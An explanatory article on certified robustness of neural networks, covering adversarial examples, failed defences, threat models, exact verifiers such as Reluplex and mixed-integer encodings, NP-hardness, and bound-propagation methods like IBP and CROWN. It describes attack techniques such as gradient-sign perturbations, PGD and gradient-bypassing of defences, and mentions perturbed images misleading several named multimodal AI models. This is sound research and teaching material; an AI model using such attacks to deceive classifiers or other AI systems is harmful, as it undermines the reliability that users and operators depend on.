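# Certified robustness of neural networks and the verification tools of ICLR 2022

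## Adversarial perturbations and robustness certificates

A neural network's prediction for an input is certified robust if there is a mathematical proof that no change to the input, within a stated limit, can alter that prediction. Most work on certified robustness concerns image classifiers. An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour in each pixel, and passes the list through layers of simple arithmetic with weights learned in training. It produces a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. Researchers began to look for proofs because a classifier can be right on nearly every photograph in a test set and still misclassify copies that a person could not tell from the originals.

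### Adversarial examples and the defences that failed

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the change to an image that most increased a network's prediction error, and found that a hardly perceptible change could make the network misclassify the image. An input changed slightly and deliberately to make a model's prediction wrong is called an adversarial example. The same change could also cause a second network, trained on different images, to misclassify the image, so the fault was not specific to one network's weights.

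The best-known adversarial example is a altered photograph of a panda that a classifier labels a gibbon. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, fooled the image classifier GoogLeNet by changing each pixel value by at most 0.007, roughly the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

Their explanation starts with a neuron that adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight of average size m. An attacker can shift the sum by ε·m·n by raising every input with a positive weight by ε and lowering every input with a negative weight by the same amount. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so at ε = 0.007 the shift is about 1,054 times the average weight. Random noise of the same size largely cancels out. If the weights are all of equal size, its typical effect is ε·m·√n, or less than three times the weight, which is why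 a network can tolerate camera noise and still be easy to attack. For deep networks, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the signs of the weights with the signs of the gradient, which show whether raising or lowering each input increases the error. With this one-step attack at ε = 0.25, a handwritten-digit classifier got 89.4% of the altered images wrong.

Newer models are still vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used a technique from 2016 to perturb images against publicly available image models. The altered images misled GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2.

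Researchers proposed many defences, such as adding adversarial examples to the training data (adversarial training), detecting altered inputs, and cleaning the input before classifying it. Most looked strong until someone tried a different attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences without proofs from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Seven worked by spoiling the gradient that an attacker follows. A typical design put a cleaning step in front of the classifier that barely changed the image but had no usable derivative. Attacks then failed because they had no gradient to follow, although the adversarial examples still existed. Athalye and colleagues ran the cleaning step normally but treated it as if it did nothing when they computed gradients. With this and two related techniques,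 they broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partially.

Defenders learned to test their methods against attacks tailored to them, but these tests did not reliably establish robustness either. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen more published defences whose developers had attempted such tests. No single attack strategy would have worked on all thirteen. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis has shown to be ineffective.

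Networks trained with the adversarial training method of Madry and colleagues, one of the nine defenses from 2018, still classified 47% of test images correctly under attack, and Athalye and colleagues did not dispute the claims made for the method. But the 47% figure covers only the attacks that people had tried. A defender has to rule out every attack, including those nobody has invented, because an attacker needs only one that works. Testing cannot do that, so the defender needs a proof, which requires first stating exactly what the attacker may do.

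### Threat models, margins and certificates

A threat model is the stated set of changes an attacker may make to an input. Work on certification usually assumes that the attacker knows everything about the network, weights included, and may move the input x to any point x′ within a distance ε, the perturbation radius. The set of permitted points is a "ball" around x, and its shape depends on the norm, that is, on how one measures the size of a change:

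- In the ℓ∞ norm, the size of a change is the largest change to any one coordinate. The ball contains every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i. In two dimensions it is a square.
- In the ℓ2 norm, the size is ordinary Euclidean length. The ball contains every x′ with √(Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)²) ≤ ε. In two dimensions it is a disc.

The choice of norm matters especially in high dimensions. Two common settings for CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32 colour images in ten classes, are ℓ∞ with ε = 8/255 and ℓ2 with ε = 0.5, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The ℓ∞ attacker may shift all 3,072 colour values in an image by 8/255 at once, a change with a Euclidean length of about 1.74, far outside the ℓ2 ball. The ℓ2 attacker may shift a single value by 0.5, which the ℓ∞ limit forbids. Neither ball contains the other, so a proof of robustness within one does not establish robustness within the other.

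A network is ε-robust at an input x if it predicts the same class for every x′ in the ball of radius ε around x. To turn this into something a program can compute, take the class c that the network predicts at x. The margin m(x′) is the score of c at x′ minus the highest score of any other class at x′. Now take its worst case:

M(x, ε) = the minimum of m(x′) over all x′ in the ball.

If M(x, ε) is positive, class c outscores every other class at every point the attacker can reach, so the prediction cannot change. A proof that M(x, ε) > 0 is a certificate for x at radius ε. One can build this proof class by class, as Li, Xie and Li (2020) do in their survey *SoK*, by finding c's smallest lead over each other class anywhere in the ball and checking that it is positive. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so each image requires nine checks.

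Proving robustness requires only a positive lower bound on M, not its exact value. Every allowed point x′ gives an upper bound m(x′) on M, and if m(x′) is negative, x′ is an adversarial example. Suppose a network has a margin of 2.0 on the original image x, the best attack lowers it to 0.4, and the best provable lower bound is −0.3. Then M lies between −0.3 and 0.4, and it remains unknown whether the network is robust at x. The margin of 2.0 does not settle this, because a large margin at x can disappear a very short distance away.

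For a linear classifier, the minimum has a closed form. Suppose there are two inputs and two classes, and class c leads by 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.2. At x = (0.5, 0.6) the lead is 0.5. The worst ℓ∞ change lowers x₁ by ε and raises x₂ by ε, using the same sign trick as in the panda image, and reduces the lead by 3ε + 2ε = 5ε. The minimum lead is therefore M = 0.5 − 5ε, and the prediction is safe for every ε below 0.1. In the ℓ2 norm, the worst change reduces the lead by √13·ε, so the safe radius is about 0.139. A deep network has no such formula because the slopes of its scores change at many places inside the ball.

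### Verifiers, and the difference between robust and certifiable

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a property, such as ε-robustness at x, and returns "holds", "violated" or "unknown". *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (Ferrari, Müller and colleagues, 2022) defines a verifier as sound if it only proves properties that hold, and complete if it can prove every property that holds. A program can trivially be sound by always returning "unknown", or complete by always returning "holds", even for false properties. The useful combination is a sound verifier that, given enough time, decides every property with a proof or a counterexample. In practice, verifiers run under a time limit, so even a complete one returns "unknown" on hard inputs.

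It follows that a network may be robust without anyone being able to show it. In their tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) treat "robust" and "certifiable" as logically independent and give a case for each direction. A model trained on heavily altered data may be hard to deceive and yet offer no means of proving so. A linear classifier always offers the means, but if its margins are small, its certificates cover next to nothing. In the example above, an input where class c leads by only 0.005 gets a perfectly valid ℓ∞ certificate with a radius of 0.001. (A certificate concerns the stability of a prediction, and the prediction may itself be wrong.)

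### Standard, empirical robust and certified accuracy

To describe a whole network, researchers count over a test set. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that the network classifies correctly. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under the attacks somebody tried. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and that a verifier has proved robust at the chosen radius. For the same test images, the same threat model and a sound verifier, the order is fixed:

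certified ≤ true robust ≤ empirical robust ≤ standard.

Accuracy under attack cannot exceed standard accuracy, because the attacker can leave the input unchanged. True robust accuracy is the quantity of interest, but for most networks nobody knows it exactly. Empirical robust accuracy is an upper bound on it, because attacks may miss adversarial examples. Certified accuracy is a lower bound, because a verifier may fail to prove that a network is robust on an input even when it is.

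Ferrari and colleagues measured all three on CIFAR-10 networks they had trained adversarially. They used an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255 and the first 100 test images, so each image counts for one percentage point. The certified figures come from their verifier, MN-BaB.

| Network | Standard | Empirical robust | Certified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet6-A | 84 | 75 | 55 | 20 |
| ResNet6-B | 79 | 71 | 67 | 4 |
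| ResNet8-A | 83 | 70 | 23 | 47 |

ResNet6-A classified 84 images correctly. Attacks fooled it on 9 of these, leaving 75. The verifier proved 55 of them robust and ran out of time on the other 20, so the true number of robust images is between 55 and 75. ResNet6-B has the same architecture but stronger regularization (pressure during training towards simpler functions). Its standard accuracy and empirical robust accuracy are lower, but its certified accuracy is 12 points higher, and its true number of robust images is between 67 and 71. Because the two ranges overlap, we can't tell from these results which model is more robust. ResNet8-A is close to a real-life example of the tutorial's robust-but-uncertifiable model. It withstood the attacks on 70 images, but nearly half of all the test images remain undecided.

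Published leaderboards mostly report the empirical figure. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, a public ranking of defended networks, has a standard accuracy of 93.6% and an empirical robust accuracy of 75.28% at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The best ordinary model reaches 99.5% standard accuracy, so the defended model is about six points less accurate on unaltered images. The 75.28% comes from the ranking's fixed set of four standard attacks. It is still an upper limit on true robust accuracy, though it is far better tested than the figures that collapsed in 2018.

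As Jung and Szyller (2026) point out in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, one new adversarial example does not contradict a claim of 75% empirical robust accuracy, since that figure already allows for failures on a quarter of the inputs. An adversarial example inside a certified radius does contradict the certificate. To test how far individual inputs can depart from the average, they gave wrong labels to training images close to a decision boundary, made these 1% of the training set, and ran adversarial training as usual. Small perturbations then restored the original label on 91.1% of the mislabeled images that the model had learned, while ordinary attacks succeeded on 36.8% of normal images. Because it relies on false labels, the experiment does not estimate the risk for real photographs. It does show that an average over a test set gives no assurance about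 any particular input, which is what a certificate covers.

### Routes to a certificate

There are four main ways to obtain one.

- Verification takes a finished network as it is and runs a verifier on each input, which can be slow: MN-BaB needed 171 seconds per image on average for ResNet6-A.
- Certified training shapes the weights so that a verifier will later succeed, usually at some cost in standard accuracy; adversarially trained networks, as Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) note in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, keep more of that accuracy but are hard to verify.
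- Lipschitz-bounded networks limit sensitivity by design: no layer can magnify a change by more than a known factor, so the margin at x yields a certified radius after a single run of the network.
- Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input, takes a majority vote and derives a radius from how clear the vote is; it works with any underlying classifier, but it needs many runs, and its guarantee holds only with high probability.

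At ICLR 2022, ETH SRI, a research group at ETH Zurich, presented a smoothing method that uses ensembles, which are groups of networks whose combined outputs are steadier under noise. The group also computed regions in which every point is proven to be an adversarial example. The conference's central tool for verifying networks without modifying them is MN-BaB, which combines constraints on several neurons at once with branch and bound, a method that splits a hard problem into easier cases.

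## Exact verification and why it is hard

A complete verifier must determine whether the worst-case margin M(x, ε) is positive, however close to zero it is. It writes the network, the allowed inputs and the failure condition as one system of constraints. Any values that satisfy every constraint include an adversarial example, and a solver's proof that no such values exist is a certificate.

### Turning a network into constraints

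Most of the system is linear. An ℓ∞ ball contributes two inequalities for each input, xᵢ − ε ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ xᵢ + ε. Each neuron takes a weighted sum z of the values in the previous layer, which is a linear equation. The condition for failure, that a rival class scores at least as high as the predicted class c, is also linear. *A Semidefinite Relaxation Based Branch-and-Bound Method for Tight Neural Network Verification* (Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio, 2023) checks each rival class by solving a separate minimisation problem, subject to the other constraints.

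The difficulty comes from the activation function. Most work on exact verification deals with ReLU networks, in which each hidden neuron outputs y = max(0, z). A neuron is active when z is positive and inactive otherwise. For a fixed choice of which neurons are active, the network is a linear function, and a linear-programming solver finds the smallest lead quickly. But N neurons have up to 2^N such activation patterns (*Learning to Split*, 2025), or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons.

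Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, left the choice of pattern to a mixed-integer solver, a standard kind of optimisation software in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose that z provably lies between l and u for every input in the ball, with l < 0 < u. They add a binary variable a and replace y = max(0, z) with

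y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u·a,  y ≤ z − l·(1 − a),  a ∈ {0, 1}.

If a = 0, the third inequality forces y to 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0, so the neuron is inactive. If a = 1, the second and fourth together give y = z, and the first requires z ≥ 0, so the neuron is active. A neuron whose z can take either sign within the ball is called unstable. Stable neurons need no binary variable, because the encoding is y = z when l ≥ 0 (always active) and y = 0 when u ≤ 0 (always inactive).

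Take a network with two inputs and three hidden neurons,

z₁ = x₁ − x₂,  z₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 0.5,  z₃ = x₁ − 2x₂,

in which class c leads its only rival by y₂ − 3y₁ + y₃ − 0.2. Let x = (0.5, 0.6) and let the ℓ∞ radius be 0.1. Then z₂ stays between 0.4 and 0.8 and is always active, while z₃ stays between −1.0 and −0.4 and is never active. Only z₁, which ranges from −0.3 to 0.1, is unstable, so two linear programs replace the eight possible patterns. With the first neuron inactive, the smallest lead is 0.2, at (0.4, 0.5). With it active, the smallest lead is 0.1, at (0.6, 0.5). The worst-case margin is 0.1, and the prediction is certified.

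Loose values of the bounds l and u make more neurons look unstable and weaken the inequalities that the solver relies on before it has fixed the value of a. Tjeng and colleagues first compute interval bounds, which are quick to compute, and solve a linear program for tighter ones only where a neuron's sign is still in doubt. The solver then took an average of 0.08 seconds per image on one classifier for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. When they computed the bounds for all valid images instead of for the small ball around each one, the average rose to 56 seconds.

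### Reluplex: repair first, split later

Some months earlier, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, had attacked the same constraints by extending the simplex algorithm. Simplex solves linear constraints by starting from a trial set of values and repeatedly adjusting a variable that is outside its bounds. Reluplex represents each ReLU as a pair of variables, z and y, and lets the two disagree for a while. It proceeds as follows:

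1. Adjust the variables until all linear equations and bounds hold, ignoring the ReLUs. If this is impossible, there is no counterexample in the current case.
2. Look for a ReLU with y ≠ max(0, z). If there is none, the values describe a real run of the network, and the input is a counterexample.
3. Repair a broken ReLU by changing z or y, then return to step 1, because the repair may have upset a linear constraint.
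4. If one ReLU keeps breaking, split the problem into two cases, one with z ≥ 0 and y = z, the other with z ≤ 0 and y = 0, and solve each separately.

Katz and colleagues work through a network with one input x and two hidden neurons, whose values are z₁ = x and z₂ = −x before the ReLU and y₁ and y₂ after it. The output is y₁ + y₂. They check whether an input between 0 and 1 can give an output between 0.5 and 1. All variables start at 0. The output is too low, so the algorithm raises it to 0.5 and raises y₁ to 0.5 to match. The linear constraints now hold, but z₁ is still 0, which violates the first ReLU. The algorithm sets z₁ to 0.5, which forces x to 0.5 and z₂ to −0.5. Both ReLUs are now consistent, so x = 0.5 is a solution, and the algorithm found it without splitting either ReLU into its active and inactive cases.

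Without step 4 the procedure might never stop. As the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains, repairing a ReLU can violate a bound, repairing the bound can break the ReLU again, and so on. Katz and colleagues split a ReLU after repairing it five times. Each split also tightens the bounds on other neurons, and they often found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was enough to determine whether each of the rest was active or inactive.

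The Reluplex paper tested its solver on the ACAS Xu networks, prototypes for aircraft collision avoidance with 300 ReLUs each. The slowest property took 110 hours to prove on 41 networks and required about 1.5 million splits, a tiny fraction of the 2³⁰⁰ possible cases. Running time also depended heavily on the perturbation radius, as a larger radius can make stable neurons unstable but never the reverse. At one input, a robustness proof took 6 seconds for a radius of 0.01, 221 seconds for 0.025 and about four hours for 0.1.

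The mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues was two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest adversarial change to MNIST images. Both approaches are still in use. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts Reluplex to convolutional networks, the usual design for images. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, still uses mixed-integer programming on smaller networks.

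### Why no verifier is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues also argued that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found flaws in both halves of the proof and repaired them. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class, because a polynomial-time method for any one of them would give one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method.

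Here the yes-or-no question is whether some allowed input produces a forbidden output. It belongs to NP because, if someone supplies the right activation pattern, a single linear program confirms the answer. To show that the question is as hard as anything in NP, the proof translates a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into networks. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses, each joining three true-or-false variables or their negations with "or", and the task is to decide whether some assignment makes every clause true. Sälzer and Lange use this formula as an example:

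(A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C) and (not B or C or D).

The network gets one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and one ReLU per clause that outputs 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false:

r₁ = max(0, 1 − A − B − C)
r₂ = max(0, A − B + C − 1)
r₃ = max(0, B − C − D)

The first output is y₁ = 1 − r₁ − r₂ − r₃, which equals 1 only if all three clauses hold. The assignment A = 1, B = 0, C = 1, D = 0 breaks the second clause and gives y₁ = 0. The assignment A = 0, B = 1, C = 1, D = 0 satisfies the formula and gives y₁ = 1.

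But inputs to a network can be fractions. If all four are ½, every r is 0 and y₁ is 1, and the same would happen for any 3-SAT formula, satisfiable or not. The network needs a second output that exposes fractions. The original proof had a component for this purpose, but Sälzer and Lange showed that it let through every value between 0 and 1. Their replacement uses two ReLUs per input t,

max(0, ½ − t) + max(0, t − ½),

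which is the distance of t from ½. Between 0 and 1, this distance reaches ½ only at the two ends. Let y₂ be 2 minus the sum of the four distances. It is 0 if every input is 0 or 1, and positive otherwise.

The formula is therefore satisfiable exactly when some choice of inputs between 0 and 1 gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0. The network has 4 inputs, 3 + 2·4 = 11 hidden neurons and 2 outputs. The networks in SAT ReLU, a set of test problems that Ladner and colleagues describe, have the same layout. A formula with v variables and c clauses gives a network with v inputs, c + 2v hidden neurons and 2 outputs.

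The construction is also a robustness problem. The allowed inputs form an ℓ∞ ball of radius ½ around the point where all inputs are ½. If the margin is defined as y₂ + 1 − y₁, it is never negative in this ball and equals 0 exactly at the satisfying assignments. Certifying the centre point therefore means proving that the formula has no solution, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

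Restricting the networks does not make verification much easier. Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem remains NP-hard (at least as hard as everything in NP) with a single hidden layer and one output, and also when all weights and biases come from a set of three values. Networks with few inputs can also be hard to verify. A network with d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n neurons per hidden layer has up to roughly n^((ℓ−1)d) linear pieces. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that going through all the pieces is essentially the best method in the worst case, assuming a standard conjecture that 3-SAT takes exponential time. Even approximating a network's largest output to within a constant factor is NP-hard.

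These results concern the worst case. Unless every problem in NP can be solved in polynomial time, no complete verifier can be fast on all networks. A given image classifier may still be easy to verify, since training does not normally produce a network that encodes a logic puzzle. Brau and colleagues take NP-completeness to rule out real-time complete verification for networks of any interesting size. They may well be right in practice, but showing this requires measured running times, not just the theorem.

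For every image in the MNIST test set, Tjeng and colleagues determined whether an ℓ∞ perturbation of at most 0.1 could make a network with 4,804 ReLUs misclassify it. This gave the network's true robust accuracy at that radius, 95.62%. Verification took 3.5 seconds per image, which is acceptable for an audit but too slow for a live system.

### Unstable neurons as the measure of difficulty

If only k neurons are unstable, a verifier has at most 2^k linear programs to solve. Extra weights and stable neurons make each program larger but do not increase the maximum number of programs. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) suggests that a network with 1,000 ReLUs, of which 100 need splitting, is probably much easier to verify than one with 200 that all need it. Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect on MNIST networks at a radius of 0.1.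 The figures are averages per image, and "certified training" means that the network was trained with provable bounds as a goal.

| Network | ReLUs | Possibly unstable | Classes ruled out early | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional, certified training | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46 |
| Small convolutional, certified training | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| Small convolutional, adversarial training | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 136 |
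| Two hidden layers, adversarial training | 400 | 55 | 4.8 | 3.7 |
| One hidden layer, certified training | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312 |

The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture and number of parameters, yet one takes almost 40 times as long to verify as the other. The large network has ten times as many ReLUs as the slower of these two but takes a third of the time. The number of unstable neurons explains only part of these differences. The slowest network in the table has fewer unstable neurons than the adversarially trained convolutional network, but the initial bounds ruled out none of the classes for it, so the solver had to handle every class.

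More direct evidence comes from Relusplitter, a tool that rewrites a network to have more unstable neurons while computing the same function. Ladner and colleagues report that properties of the rewritten network are harder to verify. The rewriting is possible because any number t equals max(0, t) − max(0, −t), so two ReLUs can replace one that is always active, and a suitable constant shift makes both of them unstable. How hard a network is to verify therefore depends on how it represents its function as well as on the function itself.

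### Searching for a counterexample first

Many verifiers attack a property before they try to prove it, because a single adversarial example shows that the property is false, while a proof has to cover every activation pattern. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at a point in the ball, takes a small step in the direction that lowers the margin fastest, moves the point back to the nearest allowed one if it has left the ball, and repeats, often from several random starting points. Each step takes little more computation than running the network forwards and backwards once, and checking a candidate takes one forward run. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal verifier in the 2026 competition, consists of PGD followed by an attempt to prove the property with linear bounds.

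If the attack fails, an adversarial example may still exist. Tjeng and colleagues compared PGD with their exact results on MNIST networks trained to withstand changes of different sizes. At a radius of 0.1, PGD found errors on 4.11% of the test images for the small convolutional network with certified training, while the true figure was 4.38%. At a radius of 0.4, for a network of the same architecture trained for larger changes, PGD found errors on 39.22% and the true figure was 48.98%, so it missed adversarial examples that the solver found for nearly one image in ten. PGD was far more likely to miss when the nearest adversarial example lay close to the edge of the ball.

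## Bounding a network's outputs with convex relaxations

A certificate needs only a positive lower bound on the worst-case margin, so a verifier doesn't have to go through activation patterns. It can replace the set of values the network can take with a larger, simpler set that contains it, and find the smallest margin there. The larger set is usually convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points) because minimising over convex sets is easy. Researchers call it a convex relaxation. If the margin is positive throughout the larger set, it is positive for the network too, but if it is negative somewhere, the verifier cannot conclude anything because the network may never reach that point.

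A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to compare the main relaxations:

z₁ = x₁ + x₂,  z₂ = x₁ − x₂,
y₁ = max(0, z₁),  y₂ = max(0, z₂),
f = 2.5 − y₁ − y₂.

Both inputs may take any value from −1 to 1, which is an ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 around (0, 0). Let f be the margin. The task is to prove f > 0. If both neurons are active, y₁ + y₂ = 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only one is active, the sum is x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂, again at most 2. The true minimum of f is therefore 0.5, which occurs at every point with x₁ = 1, so the property holds.

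### Interval bound propagation

The relaxation that requires the least computation is a box, used in interval bound propagation (IBP). IBP passes a lower and an upper limit for each neuron through the network, layer by layer. A ReLU turns the range [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. A linear layer with weights W and biases b turns a box with centre m and half-widths r into one with centre Wm + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. IBP therefore needs two matrix products per linear layer, compared with one in an ordinary run of the network. *TorchLean* (2026) includes a Lean-checked proof that limits computed this way are sound for a whole network.

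In the example, z₁ and z₂ both range from −2 to 2, so y₁ and y₂ range from 0 to 2, and

f ≥ 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5.

This proves nothing because combining the four ranges introduces an error, even though each range is exact. y₁ reaches 2 only at x = (1, 1), where y₂ is 0, and y₂ reaches 2 only at x = (1, −1), where y₁ is 0. The pairs (z₁, z₂) that the network can produce fill the diamond |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 2, while the two intervals describe a square with twice the area.

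Over many layers this kind of loss can compound. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, study networks that read a sequence and apply the same kind of update at every step. In one of their examples the state is a pair of numbers. Each step rotates the pair, shrinks it to about 85% of its length and adds half of a new input, which lies between −ε and ε, to both numbers. The true state never gets longer than about 4.7ε. But IBP has to enclose each rotated square in a larger upright one, so the half-width of its box after t steps is 2.5ε(1.2ᵗ − 1), or roughly 22,700ε after 50 steps. Xie and Alanwar prove that if each number in the state is only multiplied by a non-negative factor, as in the sequence model Mamba, repeating the update adds no error beyond what IBP loses in computing the factors and inputs of each step.

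Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) concede in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* that IBP bounds can be quite weak for general networks. They wanted to train networks for which the bounds are tight. For a network trained another way, a verifier usually needs a relaxation that tracks how neurons depend on each other.

### The triangle relaxation

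Intervals discard the relation between a neuron's input z and its output y. The triangle relaxation, which Lan and colleagues credit to a 2017 paper by Ehlers, keeps as much of this relation as a convex set can. For an unstable neuron with z between l and u, it requires

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

With z on the horizontal axis and y on the vertical axis, the graph of the ReLU is flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then rises to (u, u). The boundary of the third inequality is the straight line between the two ends of the graph. The allowed pairs fill the triangle between this line and the graph. Letting the binary variable a in the mixed-integer encoding take any value between 0 and 1 gives the same triangle.

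The relaxation is loosest at z = 0, where the true output is 0 and the upper line is at −ul/(u − l). A wider input range does not always mean a larger error. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) compares a neuron whose input ranges from −2 to 18 with one whose input ranges from −4 to 4. The first neuron's upper line is 1.0 too high at z = 8, while the second's is 2.0 too high at z = 0, even though its range is less than half as wide.

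In the example, l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper line is y ≤ z/2 + 1. Adding the lines for the two neurons gives

y₁ + y₂ ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 2 = x₁ + 2,

because x₂ appears in z₁ and z₂ with opposite signs and cancels. Hence

f ≥ 2.5 − (x₁ + 2) = 0.5 − x₁ ≥ −0.5.

The cancellation raises the bound from −1.5 to −0.5, but that remains negative, so the proof still fails.

### Backward substitution: CROWN and DeepPoly

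All the triangle inequalities of a network together form a linear program, which a standard solver can minimise. On large networks this is slow, especially since the verifier also needs the limits l and u for every unstable neuron, and each limit is a minimisation problem of its own. Two groups found a faster way at about the same time. One method is CROWN, from *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018). The other is DeepPoly, from *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019). For ReLU networks they are mathematically the same. Both keep a single lower line and a single upper line for each neuron, and trace the output back to the input:

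1. Write f as a linear function of the outputs y of the last hidden layer.
2. Replace each y by one of its two lines. If its coefficient is positive, use the lower line; if it is negative, use the upper line.
3. Replace each z by the weighted sum of earlier outputs that it stands for, and collect the terms. This step is exact.
4. Go back to step 2 for the layer before, until only the inputs remain.

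The sign rule follows from bounding f from below. A term such as −3y is smallest when y is largest, so the verifier must use the largest y the relaxation allows. The rule is reversed for an upper bound on f. Stable neurons cause no error.

The result is a linear bound f ≥ a·x + d that is valid for every allowed input. Its minimum over a ball of radius ε around x₀ has a closed form,

a·x₀ + d − ε‖a‖_q,  with 1/p + 1/q = 1,

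where p is the norm that defines the ball. For an ℓ∞ ball, ‖a‖_q is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients; for an ℓ2 ball, it is their Euclidean length. In the example both hidden neurons have coefficient −1, so the procedure uses the upper line twice and arrives at f ≥ 0.5 − x₁. Here a = (−1, 0) and d = 0.5, and the minimum is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, as before.

The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) attributes the advantage over IBP to step 3. IBP computes a range for each neuron and passes the ranges on as though they were independent. Backward substitution collects all the terms that depend on x₂ before bounding x₂.

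The sign trick from the panda image gives a point where the linear bound is lowest over a box. Li and colleagues run the network at this point because it may be a real adversarial example. In the toy network, the bound is lowest wherever x₁ = 1, but f is 0.5 there, so the apparent counterexample is spurious.

The verifier needs l and u for each unstable neuron before it can draw any lines. It finds them by treating that neuron's z as the network's output and running the same procedure, starting with the layers nearest the input. Luna, the program LeCates and Wu (2026) present in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, saves computation much as Tjeng and colleagues did. It runs IBP first and uses backward substitution only for neurons whose sign is still in doubt. The method was fast from the beginning. In 2018, Zhang and colleagues certified a radius for a network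 with over 10,000 neurons in about one minute on one processor core.

The outcome depends on the shape of the ball as well as on the network. Suppose the attacker in the example has to stay within an ℓ2 ball of radius 1, the disc that fits inside the square. Then z₁ and z₂ lie between −√2 and √2, and the upper lines become y ≤ z/2 + √2/2. Backward substitution now gives

f ≥ 2.5 − √2 − x₁ ≥ 1.5 − √2 ≈ 0.086,

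which proves the property on the disc, where the true minimum is also 0.5.

### Adjustable lower slopes: α-CROWN

An unstable neuron has only one sensible upper line, the top side of the triangle, but many possible lower lines. Any line y ≥ αz with α between 0 and 1 lies on or below the ReLU. Fast-Lin, a predecessor of CROWN, gave the lower line the same slope as the upper one. CROWN and DeepPoly choose it by a rule of thumb, typically 0 or 1 depending on l and u. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, made the slopes adjustable, and the resulting method goes by the name α-CROWN. If L(x, α) is the linear lower bound that backward substitution produces for a given set of slopes, α-CROWN looks for

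max over α of (min over x of L(x, α)).

The inner minimum has the closed form above. For the outer maximum, the program computes how the bound changes with each slope and adjusts the slopes step by step, as in training a network. Every choice of slopes gives a sound bound, so the program can stop at any time.

To see the effect, keep the two hidden neurons but let the output be g = y₁ + y₂ − x₁. Both coefficients are now positive, so the lower lines apply:

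g ≥ α₁z₁ + α₂z₂ − x₁ = (α₁ + α₂ − 1)x₁ + (α₁ − α₂)x₂.

If each slope has to be 0 or 1, all four combinations give a lower bound of −1. With α₁ = α₂ = ½, the terms cancel and the lower bound is 0, which is the exact minimum of g.

The slopes don't affect the bound on the original output f. Both coefficients are −1, so backward substitution uses only the upper lines, which are fixed. In a deeper network, the slopes would usually matter even for an output like f, because a coefficient can change sign during backward substitution and the limits l and u of later neurons depend on the lower lines of earlier ones. Neither effect arises in the toy network, which has a single hidden layer and limits that are already exact.

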